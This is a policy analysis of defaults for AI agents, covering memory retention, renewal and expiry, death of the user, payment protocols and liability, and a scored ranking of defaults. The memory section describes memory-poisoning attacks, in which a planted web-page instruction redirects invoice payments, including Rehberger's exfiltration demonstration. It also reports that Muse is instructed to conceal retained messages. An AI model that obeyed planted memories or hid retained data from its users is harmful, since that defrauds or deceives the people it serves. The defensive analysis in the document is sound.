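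Until the law is clearer, the defaults for delegation will affect who can prove what. An airline that received a token with a $420 limit could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the agent could spend $700. The same token would make it harder for the user to disown a $400 purchase. If the permission just said "arrange my trip", a court would have to guess what the user had authorized. Confirmation steps may also matter. Under the electronic transactions law adopted by 49 US states, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with an automated system can get relief if the system offers no way to correct it. It is less clear what happens when the person's own agent makes the mistake. Any of these arguments would require a record of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

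## Choosing defaults for memory and continued operation

If the traveller cancels the Lisbon trip and every token expires within the hour, the personal agent may still have the traveller's passport details and a note about disliking early flights. It may keep watching fares because nobody told it to stop, and the account it opened with the airline may stay open for years. Separate defaults govern what an agent remembers, whether it keeps running unattended, and whether its accounts and authority persist after its principal stops paying attention.

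### What ChatGPT, Dots and Muse remember

Applications store an agent's memory, so protocols have little effect on it. For example, when MCP dropped sessions in July 2026, no assistant remembered less about its user as a result.

OpenAI switched memory on by default when it began testing the feature in ChatGPT in February 2024, according to a news report reproduced by techyes. Google did the same with a similar feature in Gemini in August 2025. ChatGPT's memory was at first mainly a list of saved items. The newer system, which OpenAI began giving to paying US users in June 2026, revises what it has stored as time passes (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). Depending on the user's plan and region, it can draw on past chats, files and connected email, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

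Users seem to choose little of what an AI stores in memory. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. The AI had initiated most of them, and they often contained psychological or personal information.

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so a user who wants to remove a fact has to delete the saved memory and every chat, file and connected email that contains it. According to OpenAI, disconnecting an app doesn't delete conversations that already used its data. In its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, OpenAI promises to remove deleted personal data within 30 days, except when it needs the data for security, safety or legal reasons, or has already separated the data from the account for training.

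OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented Dots in September 2026 as "always-on agents", each with its own computer and access to the apps its user connects. A dot starts with context from ChatGPT memory, learns how its user likes to work and continues between conversations, according to *Getting started with your dot*. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

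OpenAI has chosen different defaults for workplaces. Dots have been available to eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers since 18 November unless an administrator opts out, though each employee has to create one. But in healthcare and regulated workspaces, the newer memory system stays off until an administrator makes it available.

Meta's Muse keeps more detailed records. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions and found that every hour the agent updates its files on the user and on people mentioned in messages it has read, including people who don't use Muse. The files cover disputes and alliances among friends, and which kinds of prompt the user responds to. Users can open and export these files, which is unusually transparent. But when a user asks Muse to forget something, the original message may remain in the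 chat, and Meta instructs the agent not to mention this.

| | ChatGPT memory, which Dots start from | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting setting | On in the 2024 test; newer system off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | On, with hourly updates |
| How long it lasts | Saved items stay until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days in logs | Until the user asks Muse to forget, though the original message may remain |
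| Whether the company can read it | Yes; even locked chats have no end-to-end encryption | Yes, as of October 2026; Meta has promised encryption against its own access |
| Use in improving products | Personal accounts, if the training setting is on; business accounts excluded by default | Lessons with identifying details removed; separate setting for training on conversations |
| Export | Conversations and account data | A copy of Muse's files |

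OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT* explains that locking a conversation hides it from someone borrowing the phone but doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it. When Meta launched Muse in the EU on 7 December, it provided separate controls for what the agent may read and whether conversations may train its models, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026). This is a good default because someone who needs an agent to read their email hasn't thereby agreed to help train a model.

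### How many hours it takes to leave

Accumulated memory creates a switching cost rather than a network effect, because a user can change agents without waiting for anyone else. That cost can still be large, for example when someone who has used a personal agent for a year has to teach a new one. The quantities in this example are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

| What the old agent knew | Time to teach it again | Nothing moves | Instructions and tasks move | Memories move too |
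|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 instructions and preferences | 3 minutes each | 2 h | 0 | 0 |
| 10 recurring tasks | 30 minutes each | 5 h | 0 | 0 |
| 30 people the user deals with | 4 minutes each | 2 h | 2 h | 15 min of checking |
| 100 small corrections | 2 minutes each | 3 h 20 min | 3 h 20 min | 50 min of checking |
| 8 connected apps | 5 minutes each | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min |
| **Total** | | **13 h** | **6 h** | **1 h 45 min** |

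If the user values an hour at $25, switching costs $325 when nothing carries over. At a competitor that charges $5 a month less, the user would need 65 months to recover that. This falls to 30 months if instructions and tasks carry over, and to about nine if memories do too. Someone who mostly asks an assistant questions would lose far less, since recurring tasks make up the largest part of the total. The estimate leaves out the mistakes a new agent makes while it learns, which may put people off more than the hours do.

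As a crude workaround, a user can ask the old agent to write down everything in its memory, then paste the answer into the new one. Anthropic was already encouraging people to bring memories to Claude this way in October 2025. The answer may be incomplete, though. For example, ChatGPT's own memory summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT can draw on.

### The case for open protocols for context

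In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) expect the winning AI companies to be those that control context, which is what an application knows about its user and the user's work. They argue that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so companies will compete on context instead. Each conversation improves an application's answers, better answers attract more users, and those users supply more context. A newcomer with an equally good model would still lose if users couldn't move their context to it.

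MCP helps with part of this, but it gives access only to the data that companies choose to expose. In August 2025, OpenAI did not let outside developers read a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent. Moure and colleagues propose that assistants act as MCP servers as well as clients, so that one assistant could request another's memory. A user could also keep everything in a separate memory hub that each assistant reads and updates. If companies refused, competition authorities might treat requiring customers to use a company's own memory store as illegal tying, which means forcing customers to take one product to get another.

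They use banking as a precedent. EU law requires banks to give licensed companies free access to account data when the customer agrees, and a largely voluntary standard in the United States covers 114 million customer connections. The comparison is useful for permissions and liability but weaker for content, because an account balance means the same thing at every bank, while a note such as "keep it short" may make sense only to the agent that wrote it.

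Moure and colleagues acknowledge that open protocols don't guarantee competition. The web and email ran on open standards, yet Google came to dominate browsers and email. Portable memory would therefore make it easier to leave an agent without ensuring that a better one exists. The proposal still deserves support on narrower grounds, because a user who can leave easily has some protection if an agent's maker raises prices or starts favouring advertisers.

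### Errors and planted instructions can move too

Memory lets an attack outlast a single conversation. Suppose an attacker hides a sentence in a web page, and the sentence says that the user's invoices should be paid to a particular bank account. The agent reads the page during a harmless task and saves the sentence. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The application loads the saved memories with the request, and the model treats the sentence as something the user once said.

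In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack of this kind by planting a memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app send him the user's later conversations. *Meta's Muse AI Profiles Users and Non-Users Hourly* (Cross, 2026) notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software security flaws, now lists memory poisoning among its top ten risks for agents.

Ordinary mistakes can last just as long. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes a hypothetical agent that submits an outdated medical record and causes its user to lose a public benefit. It also warns that a weakness in one connected service could expose what the agent learned from other services, and that no standards govern how agents store, separate or reuse memory.

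Moving memory between agents makes these problems harder to trace. The new agent might receive the line about invoices without any sign that it came from a web page. An export format should record where each entry came from, when the agent saved it and whether the user confirmed it. The importing software should treat entries as information, never as commands, and hold back anything that came from outside content until the user has checked it. A signature from the old provider would prove that nobody had altered the file in transit, but not that its contents were true.

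Exports also raise a privacy problem, since Muse's files describe friends who never gave their consent. The files record how best to nudge the user too, which few people would want to hand to another company. Users should be able to leave both kinds of entry out.

These objections are good reasons to check imports but weak reasons to forbid exports. A planted instruction also does damage in a closed system, where the user may be less likely to find it. Storing less is a better way to reduce both risks. Moure and colleagues suggest that assistants stop using long-term memory when a conversation turns to health, money trouble or a personal crisis, unless the user opts in. Software will sometimes fail to recognise such conversations, so it would help to give other entries an end date too. Entries could lapse after eighteen months without use. A one-year limit would be too short, because it could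 delete what the agent needs for an annual tax return.

### What Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Notion have promised

In December 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and the workplace software maker Notion backed a letter from a group called Interoperable Context. They want people to be able to switch agents without losing their instructions, skills (reusable descriptions of how to do a task), plugins and documents. They commit to supporting existing standards, including MCP, and to developing new ones together where none exist.

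They make an exception for conversation histories, memories and personalisation, which users and platforms may reasonably expect to be "kept private within an agent or host platform". In the worked estimate, the promise would cut the time needed to leave from 13 hours to six, and most of those six hours would be due to the exception.

The privacy argument for the exception is only partly convincing. Users have good reason to keep their memories private from other companies, but that doesn't explain why they shouldn't be able to take them along when they switch. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping those memories, because they make ChatGPT hard to leave. The letter sets no deadline, and its list of collaborators doesn't include Google, Meta or Anthropic. Buyers should treat the letter as a statement of intent and include the right to export memories in their contracts.

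### Run until stopped, or stop unless renewed?

Users can pause a dot at any time. Once Muse has a goal, it "advances the work on its own", according to Meta (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). A pause button works well for a user who is paying attention, but it can't help someone who has forgotten the agent exists. Alternatively, the agent could stop on a set date unless its principal renews it.

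Companies have long dealt with forgotten machine accounts, which are logins that programs use. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had broken in through an old test account, then used an old test application that still had extensive access to its corporate systems. In November 2023 attackers broke into Cloudflare using one access token and three machine accounts. Cloudflare had not replaced them after a breach at its sign-in supplier because it wrongly believed they were unused. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reported in 2025 that 70% of the valid credentials it had found in public code in 2022 still worked. None of these cases involved AI agents, but agents hold the same kinds of credentials and people can create them much faster.

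Requiring users to renew their agents can keep forgotten agents from accumulating. Suppose a service has a million users, 5,000 of them die each year, and families never find one in five of the agents left behind. If agents run until somebody stops them, 1,000 more are left running each year, for a total of 10,000 after a decade. If users have to renew every 90 days, an agent outlives its user by 45 days on average, so about 600 would be running without a living user at any moment, and that number wouldn't grow. The service would have to send about four million renewal requests a year, nearly all to people who want their agents to continue.

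Many of those people would tap "renew" without reading. That matters less here than with approvals for dangerous commands, because the renewal request mainly checks that someone is still there. But the agent must not be able to answer it. An agent with access to the user's email could follow a renewal link, so the check should use something like the fingerprint or face unlock on the user's phone.

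Expiry can also stop something important. In February 2020 Microsoft Teams went down for several hours because Microsoft had let a security certificate expire. A person in hospital may miss a renewal while relying on an agent to pay their rent. The agent could wind down in stages. After a missed renewal, it would take on nothing new, continue essential payments the user had marked in advance, and alert a person the user had named. It would stop completely a month or two later. Deleting its memory should wait longer still, since deletion is irreversible and an executor may need the records.

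### When a user dies or a firm closes

A human representative's authority generally ends when the principal dies or, under the modern American rule, when the representative learns of the death. A software agent receives this information only if someone enters it or it appears in a message the agent processes. Until then, the agent might keep ordering groceries and answering friends' messages in the dead person's name.

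Existing safeguards can fail because they may mistake an agent's activity for the user's. Google, for example, may delete personal accounts unused for two years, but an agent that checks the inbox every morning could make an account appear to be in use. A failed payment would probably stop an agent on a paid plan once the bank closed the user's account, but this safeguard wouldn't apply to the free version of Muse.

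After a user dies, relatives may not know which services the agent had joined. Even if they do, deleting an account from within ChatGPT requires signing in, according to OpenAI. Apple and Google already let people name someone who can receive their data after death. Agent makers could offer a narrower power, letting the named person stop the agent and cancel its credentials but not read its memory.

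When an agent's owner dies, money in an ordinary bank account passes to the estate, but money in a digital wallet could become inaccessible if the only key is on the agent's computer and that computer is wiped. When an agent expires, its provider should freeze its spending and return the balance to an account chosen in advance. Requiring a person or company to renew an agent would also stop ownerless agents that earn their own income, if whoever runs the computers enforces the requirement.

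When a firm closes, its agents may keep running until the cloud bill goes unpaid, and whoever buys its internet domain can take over its identity. In January 2025, Dylan Ayrey of the security company Truffle Security described buying a failed start-up's domain and recreating its staff email addresses. He could then use Google sign-in to enter former employees' accounts at services including Slack and ChatGPT. Agents face a similar danger because, under Web Bot Auth, providers publish their keys on their own domains. Someone who bought a lapsed domain could publish new keys there and sign requests as the old provider. Sites should therefore treat a domain that has changed hands as a new provider, which requires a way to detect the change of ownership.

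If an agent's maker fails, users may lose both the agent and control of where its memory ends up, unless the law or their contract protects them. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' data was among the assets it sold. An agent's files on its user and the user's friends could be similarly valuable.

### Which choices one firm could reverse

An agent's maker can decide alone whether memory is on by default, how long entries last, whether "forget" also deletes the original message, and how often users must renew the agent's permission to keep running. It could change any of these settings in an update, as Apple did with its tracking prompt. A change would protect future data, but it couldn't retrieve files that another company had already copied or undo lessons drawn from old conversations. Makers have commercial reasons to keep extensive memory and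 leave agents running, so regulators and large buyers may have to ask for safer settings.

One company can also offer exports without waiting for others, but their value depends on whether other agents can read them. A company with many users loses more from exporting than it gains. Smaller competitors have the opposite incentive, so useful import tools will probably arrive before complete exports. Translation software would help old formats coexist, so the choice of format is easier to correct later than a shared identifier.

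Ending an agent's authority everywhere is the hardest change, because it needs cooperation from every service that accepted its credentials. An agent's maker can shut down the program, but a copied key may still open an account elsewhere. A few large sign-in companies could reduce the problem by refusing to issue credentials without an end date. Browser makers and certificate issuers agreed to a similar limit for websites in April 2025, cutting the maximum life of a web certificate in stages to 47 days by 2029. They had to do this gradually because many sites relied on longer certificates. Agent services could set short limits now, before their customers build systems that depend on permanent credentials.

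## Choosing defaults for payments

If an agent spends money badly, changing its settings afterwards doesn't bring the money back. Whether the principal recovers it depends on how the agent paid and on laws written long before software could make purchases.

### How an agent pays

Visa and Mastercard let an agent pay with a substitute card number tied to that agent. The user adds a card, the issuing bank checks that the request is genuine, and the card network creates the substitute number. At checkout, the agent presents this number, the network matches it to the real card, and the bank approves or declines the charge as usual. The user can cancel the substitute number without replacing the card. Mastercard lets only registered agents pay this way, as the payments commentator David Birch notes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026).

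Card rules were not designed for purchases by AI agents. *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, explains that the rules are based on the assumption that whoever presents a card is the cardholder or someone the cardholder gave it to. Fraud checks added later mostly try to confirm that the cardholder is present, but people use agents to buy things without having to be present.

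Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates a signed record of what the user authorised. It doesn't move money, so a card or some other method still has to make the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes what happens when the user is present:

1. The merchant signs a checkout, which lists the goods and the price.
2. Ordinary software, which must not be a language model, shows the checkout to the user. The user signs two records called mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment.
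3. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
4. The merchant checks that the other mandate matches the checkout, then takes the payment.

A user who will be away signs limits in advance. The agent later signs the particular purchase, and the merchant and the payment companies check it against those limits.

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase designed x402 for payments directly over the web. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. When an agent requests something, such as a page of market data, the server replies with the code, a price and a payment address. The agent then signs a transfer of stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and repeats its request with the signature attached. The server, or a company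 working for it, checks the signature and has the transfer recorded on a public ledger, and the server sends the data. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, and fees can be low enough for payments of a few cents.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises the checkout and relies on existing systems to move the money. The agent sends its order with a restricted payment credential, which the merchant charges through a payment processor. Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?* likewise describes the Agentic Commerce Protocol as handling checkout, and AP2 as handling authorisation. If the payment is made by card, the card's dispute rules apply whichever checkout protocol the agent used.

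### An agent buys the wrong calculator

Suppose the parent asks the agent to buy the graphing calculator a maths course requires, for up to $200. The agent pays $200 for a model the course doesn't allow. The shop has done nothing wrong, because it delivered what the agent ordered.

| | Card credential for the agent | AP2 record with a card payment | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the mistake? | The parent, from the receipt or the parcel | The parent, before paying, if they review the checkout; the shop, if the signed limits name a model | The parent, from the agent's records or the parcel |
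| Who can reverse it? | The shop, or the bank if a dispute succeeds | The same, with better evidence | Only the seller |
| By when? | The shop's return period, often 30 days; usually about 120 days for a card dispute | The same | Whenever the seller agrees |
| Who bears the loss if the shop refuses a return? | Probably the parent | The parent, if they approved that model or their limits allowed it; possibly the shop, if the purchase broke the limits | The parent |

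If the agent paid with only a card credential, most of the companies involved couldn't recognise the mistake. The shop knows which calculator it sold but not what the parent asked for, and the bank usually sees only the shop and the amount. The agent's maker may have both the request and the order, so it is probably best placed to catch this kind of error.

AP2 gives the user a chance to notice an agent's mistake before paying. The first version of AP2 describes an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red. If the user approves the cart anyway, their signature is evidence that they accepted the blue pair. If the agent buys without asking and breaks the limits the user signed, comparing the order with those limits shows the discrepancy. But each payment network still decides who pays, and version 0.2 doesn't cover how disputes are handled.

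The current version of AP2 requires merchants to check the user's limits with ordinary code. Code can check a price or a product number, but it can't check "allowed on the course" unless the agent has already turned that phrase into a list of models, and the agent may have made its mistake while doing that. AP2 is therefore much better at catching an agent that breaks its written limits than one that wrote them badly.

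An x402 payment is final once it is on the ledger. The seller can choose to refund the buyer, but no bank can force it to. A stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze tokens, usually for the police or a court, but it doesn't settle disputes between buyers and sellers.

An agent's maker can also arrange protection by contract. Meta's Muse can pay through Link, a Stripe service that creates a one-time card for each purchase. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Link offers Muse users free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. That could completely solve the parent's problem, although the companies offer this protection voluntarily and could presumably narrow it later.

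### Does the $50 limit cover a misunderstanding?

In the 1960s, American banks mailed millions of credit cards to people who hadn't asked for them, and thieves intercepted some. In 1970, Congress limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. Cardholders have this protection without having to choose it or know about it. A bank that wants its customer to pay more also has to prove that the customer authorised the charge.

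This default has lasted more than half a century. Congress never raised the $50 limit, which would be over $400 today if adjusted for inflation, and Visa and Mastercard now promise most cardholders that they will pay nothing for fraud. Since banks and merchants bear most of the losses, they have had good reason to invest in detecting fraud. A 1978 law gave debit card users weaker protection. Their liability rises to $500 or more if they are slow to report a problem.

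The limit probably doesn't cover the calculator purchase. A credit card charge is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit. The parent gave the agent authority to buy a calculator and received one.

An old case suggests that the $50 cap on a customer's liability might not apply even when an agent exceeds its spending limit. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a customer lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate spent about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the cap didn't apply because the customer had authorised the use of the card. The customer said he had also written to American Express asking it to stop charges at $1,000, but this made no difference. Similarly, under official guidance on debit cards, a customer who gives someone access is fully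 liable if that person exceeds the customer's instructions, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transactions.

Both rules concern people, and a court might treat an agent as a faulty tool rather than an untrustworthy friend. That would hardly help the parent, because a purchase made with a tool is the parent's own. Signed limits, such as the $420 limit in the Lisbon booking, might help more because the seller would know how much the agent was allowed to spend.

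If a thief steals an agent's payment credential and uses it, the $50 limit should apply as it does to a stolen card number. The outcome is less clear if a malicious web page tricks the agent into paying. For bank transfers, federal guidance from 2021 treats a payment as unauthorised if a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a password and then moves the money. Banks usually treat the payment as authorised if the customer is tricked into sending the money personally. An agent that falls for the trick on its own and pays using the customer's access resembles both cases.

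Credit card holders can also dispute billing errors within 60 days of the statement, including charges for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, though in this case the seller did. Stablecoin users have fewer protections. In January 2025, the US consumer finance regulator proposed extending the electronic payment rules to some stablecoin accounts, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

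European law partly avoids the problem by letting consumers return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. A parent in France could send the calculator back without proving what the agent misunderstood, though they might have to pay the postage. For ordinary goods, a right like this would probably help users more than a wider definition of "unauthorised", which would require banks to judge whether an agent had interpreted a request correctly. The right would not help with concert tickets or most digital goods.

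### Spending caps that add up

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines several limits a user can sign, including a maximum for each payment, a list of permitted shops and a total budget for repeated purchases. In its sample, a user allows up to $200 at one shop, the permission expires after an hour, and the agent spends $199. The expiry time is optional, but version 0.2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task. Developers should make that their default rather than leave the field empty.

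The same document is inconsistent about the units for payment limits. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, so $200 should appear as 20000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. If the agent's software writes limits in cents and the company checking them reads dollars, a $200 cap becomes $20,000. Google and its partners can fix this easily now, but it would be much harder once many companies had written software around one reading or the other.

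As with the separate limits in the Lisbon booking, a cap on each purchase doesn't limit total spending, so a safe default also needs a cumulative budget. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Several purchases may fit within that budget before a later one exceeds it, even though the card is still valid and the shop has made no mistake.

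If all of an agent's payments go through one wallet provider or bank, that company can track the total spent. Tracking the total is harder when the agent uses several cards, because no single company sees all the spending. The simplest default is therefore to give an agent one payment account for each budget.

### When should the agent ask?

An approval threshold is the price above which an agent has to ask before buying. Asking is worthwhile if

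chance of a mistake × chance that the user notices it × money lost > value of the user's time.

Suppose the agent gets 2% of purchases wrong, the user catches half of those mistakes when asked, and checking takes one minute. At $25 an hour, that minute is worth about 42 cents. If a purchase is non-refundable, the agent should ask when the price is above roughly $42, because asking then prevents an expected loss of more than 42 cents (0.02 × 0.5 × $42). If the user can return the item and loses only 15% of the price in postage and trouble, the threshold rises to about $280.

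These numbers are invented, but they show why using the same dollar threshold for every purchase works badly. A threshold of $100 would be too high for concert tickets and too low for most goods that the user can return. Asking for approval more often could also make people less attentive, as seems to happen with coding agents, and they would then catch fewer mistakes each time. The threshold should apply to the total spent on a task, or an agent could avoid it by splitting one purchase into several.

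Many people seem uneasy about letting an agent spend their money. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments. Survey answers don't reliably predict what people do once a product can save them time, but they are a reason to start new users with approval for every purchase and let them raise the threshold for approval themselves.

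### Which payments should be reversible?

Reversible payments protect buyers at some cost to sellers. Customers sometimes receive what they bought and then claim that the charge was fraudulent. Agents could make this claim more believable because the customer can blame the software. Any dispute process for a two-cent web page payment would cost more than the payment itself.

Agents could therefore use irreversible payments for small digital purchases and a reversible method for anything larger, unless the user agrees otherwise. The agent needs this default because users may never see which payment method it chose. A shop might offer 3% off for stablecoins to avoid card fees and disputes. An agent told to find the lowest price would probably take the discount, which would save $6 on the $200 calculator but give up the possibility of a card dispute.

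### What should a record of intent prove?

A signed record gives both sides evidence in a dispute, but it also gives companies a reason to collect signatures from people who aren't paying attention. If the parent approves a checkout that shows only a long product number, the signature proves they tapped a button but is weak evidence that they understood the order. A fair default would count a signature against the user only if the screen described the item in plain words and pointed out anything that differed from the request.

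The user should also get a copy of the purchase records. Under version 0.2, the shopping agent or the merchant may be able to supply the signed record of the goods in a dispute, but the specification doesn't cover how long anyone must keep it. If the parent has since changed agents, the merchant they are disputing with might hold the only remaining copy. The user's copy needs to include the limits, the checkout and the receipt, but not the conversation about why the parent needed a calculator.

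### May an agent hold a balance?

A small balance is an effective spending cap. An agent with $20 in its wallet and no way to add more can't lose more than $20, even if someone tricks it. Programmers who use agents to buy data in tiny amounts have good reason to fund them this way.

The harder question is who owns the money. Birch writes that agents don't have "money, rights or liabilities. (Yet.)", so the account always belongs to a person or company. Banks and card companies enforce this by checking their customers' identities. A stablecoin ledger lets whoever holds a wallet's secret key spend from it without an identity check, and the key can be stored on a server with no owner's name attached. An agent that earned more than it spent could therefore keep paying for its own computing after its owner had gone.

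An agent could have the benefits of a balance without this risk if its wallet were a sub-account of a named person or company, with a cap on its funds and no automatic top-ups. Earnings above the cap would go to the owner. Wallet companies could make this the default, but a developer can create an unrestricted stablecoin wallet without any company's help. Sellers and hosting companies would therefore have to refuse larger payments from unidentified agents. The smallest payments would probably remain anonymous.

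### How much agents were buying by late 2026

The clearest public figures come from Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 21 October. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of Muse users shopped with it, and the average purchase was over $200. Stripe had to raise its credit limits in the first week because volumes were higher than expected.

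Zuckerberg didn't give the number of purchases or their total value. If a quarter of the 10 million had each bought one $200 item, the total would be $500 million. If "people using Muse" means its daily users, the same calculation gives $125 million. Some may have bought several things and others may only have browsed, so both totals are guesses. But at an average of $200, agents are already buying things that people would want to be able to return.

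Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps to complete. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta would also gain influence over which sellers people find. If Meta kept the fee when a user returned an item, it would earn as much from helping someone buy the wrong calculator as the right one. Refunding the fee along with the purchase price would be a sensible default.

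Elsewhere, there is more evidence that agents can make payments than that they often do. Birch reports that Visa announced live agent transactions in Europe in July with more than 30 banks and merchants, and that Mastercard has enabled all its European issuers. But Danske Bank and Mastercard were still celebrating Denmark's first payment made entirely by an AI agent. AP2 launched with more than 60 partners, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, but in July 2026 the website-testing company Lumar classed it as in early pilots, with no verified outside deployment in production.

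### Efforts to make the protocols work together

On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical standards behind chip cards, released a draft framework for agent payments. The draft proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where companies could register what a consumer has authorised, look it up and keep it current before, during and after a payment. A grocery budget would then have one running total even if the agent used several shops and cards. Public comments closed on 30 September, and nobody has to adopt the proposal.

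A shared record would solve a real problem, but it could also reveal what people plan to buy, how much they can spend and which instructions they have given their agents. If the service that keeps the record has to approve each purchase, its operator could also stop an agent from buying anything. Budgets held at one bank don't need such a service. It would be safer to use it only for budgets that span several accounts, and to store only a running total there, without listing purchases.

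The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on the record of user consent. Google gave the alliance AP2 in April, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user approved. The alliance's technology chief, Nishant Kaushik, describes AP2 as the way to express a user's consent and Verifiable Intent as the evidence for it. He wants a common standard partly so that agent payments don't get locked into proprietary systems. In September, Ant International, a payments company, began working with Visa and Mastercard on a shared way to identify agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026).

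### Rivalry or rule by the card networks?

Competition may well keep payment standards open to change. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one standard to win, because probably none will. A shop can accept several protocols at once, just as it accepts several cards, and payment processors can translate between protocols. AP2 works with any payment method, so a user could switch from a card to a bank transfer and keep the same signed limits. Its designers also replaced the first version's three types of mandate with two, and each type now carries a version number so that software can recognise an incompatible revision.

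This makes it unlikely that the industry will get stuck with one message format. Competition between protocols has much less effect on the rules for who bears a loss, because several of the protocols leave those rules to the payment network. Muse, for instance, pays through Link with a one-time card. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that Visa and Mastercard are competing to control the rules for authentication and authorization as well as to carry the payments. They and four other card networks also own EMVCo.

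The card networks have used liability to change an industry before. In October 2015 they made US shops that couldn't read chip cards pay for counterfeit-card fraud, which banks had usually covered. Shops could keep their old terminals, but doing so became expensive, and most large retailers had chip readers within a few years. The networks could do the same for agents by making merchants liable for orders they accept without a signed record. Merchants would then have a strong reason to adopt whichever format the networks recognised, and to turn away agents that didn't use it.

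The card networks will probably set most of the rules that matter for consumer purchases, whatever happens to the protocols. Stablecoins give sellers an alternative, but buyers have little reason to want one that removes their right to dispute a charge. Stablecoins are more likely to take over payments between machines, where purchases are too small to justify card fees.

A card network can change a liability rule on a date it chooses, and a legislature can overrule the network, as Congress did in 1970 when the card industry was still young. The networks' control is therefore a different problem from a standard that nobody can replace. Two defaults deserve a regulator's attention before shopping by agents becomes routine: who pays when an agent misunderstands a request, and whether card networks give the agent makers they remove the same protections that an identity register should. Those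 protections matter because an agent can't do much shopping without card payments.

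## Ranking the defaults and deciding when to act

Standards groups and regulators can't work on every default at once. Some defaults will be about as easy to correct in 2030 as they are now, so it makes sense to start with those that will get harder to correct. Choosing them requires a rough way to compare defaults as different as a login rule and a refund policy.

### How to score a default

One method is to score each default from 1 to 5 on four questions and multiply the scores.

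| Question | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm would a wrong choice do? | Small losses that people can recover | Serious harm to many people, or power that nobody can take back |
| How difficult would it be to change later? | One company could change it in an update | Many independent parties would have to move together |
| How much room is there to influence it now? | The choice is settled, or out of reach | Standards and products are still forming |
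| How likely is the market to leave it unfixed? | Companies lose customers until they fix it | Companies gain by leaving it alone |

The reversal-cost checklist for internet protocols is a guide to scoring difficulty. Multiplying the scores gives a total from 1 to 625. This works better than adding them because a very low score on any question is a good reason to work on something else. For instance, if companies are already losing customers over a harmful default, a regulator can probably leave them to fix it.

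### Ten defaults in order

The scores are this reference's own judgement. Each row describes the safe setting, and the harm score estimates what would happen without it.

| Safe default | Harm | Difficulty | Room | Market | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation reaches every agent in a chain | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| A person or company answers for every agent | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 320 |
| Credentials and permissions expire | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 240 |
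| Servers with private data require authentication | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 192 |
| Agents disclose that they are agents | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 180 |
| Permissions cover only the task | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 144 |
| Agents shut down unless someone renews them | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 96 |
| Users can export an agent's memory | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Larger payments are reversible | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 54 |
| Agents have a total spending cap | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 48 |

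Small differences between the totals are not meaningful. Required authentication scores 192, but it would score 54 if every answer were one point lower and 500 if every answer were one point higher. The broad order is more reliable, since adding the answers instead of multiplying them gives the same order, except for two ties.

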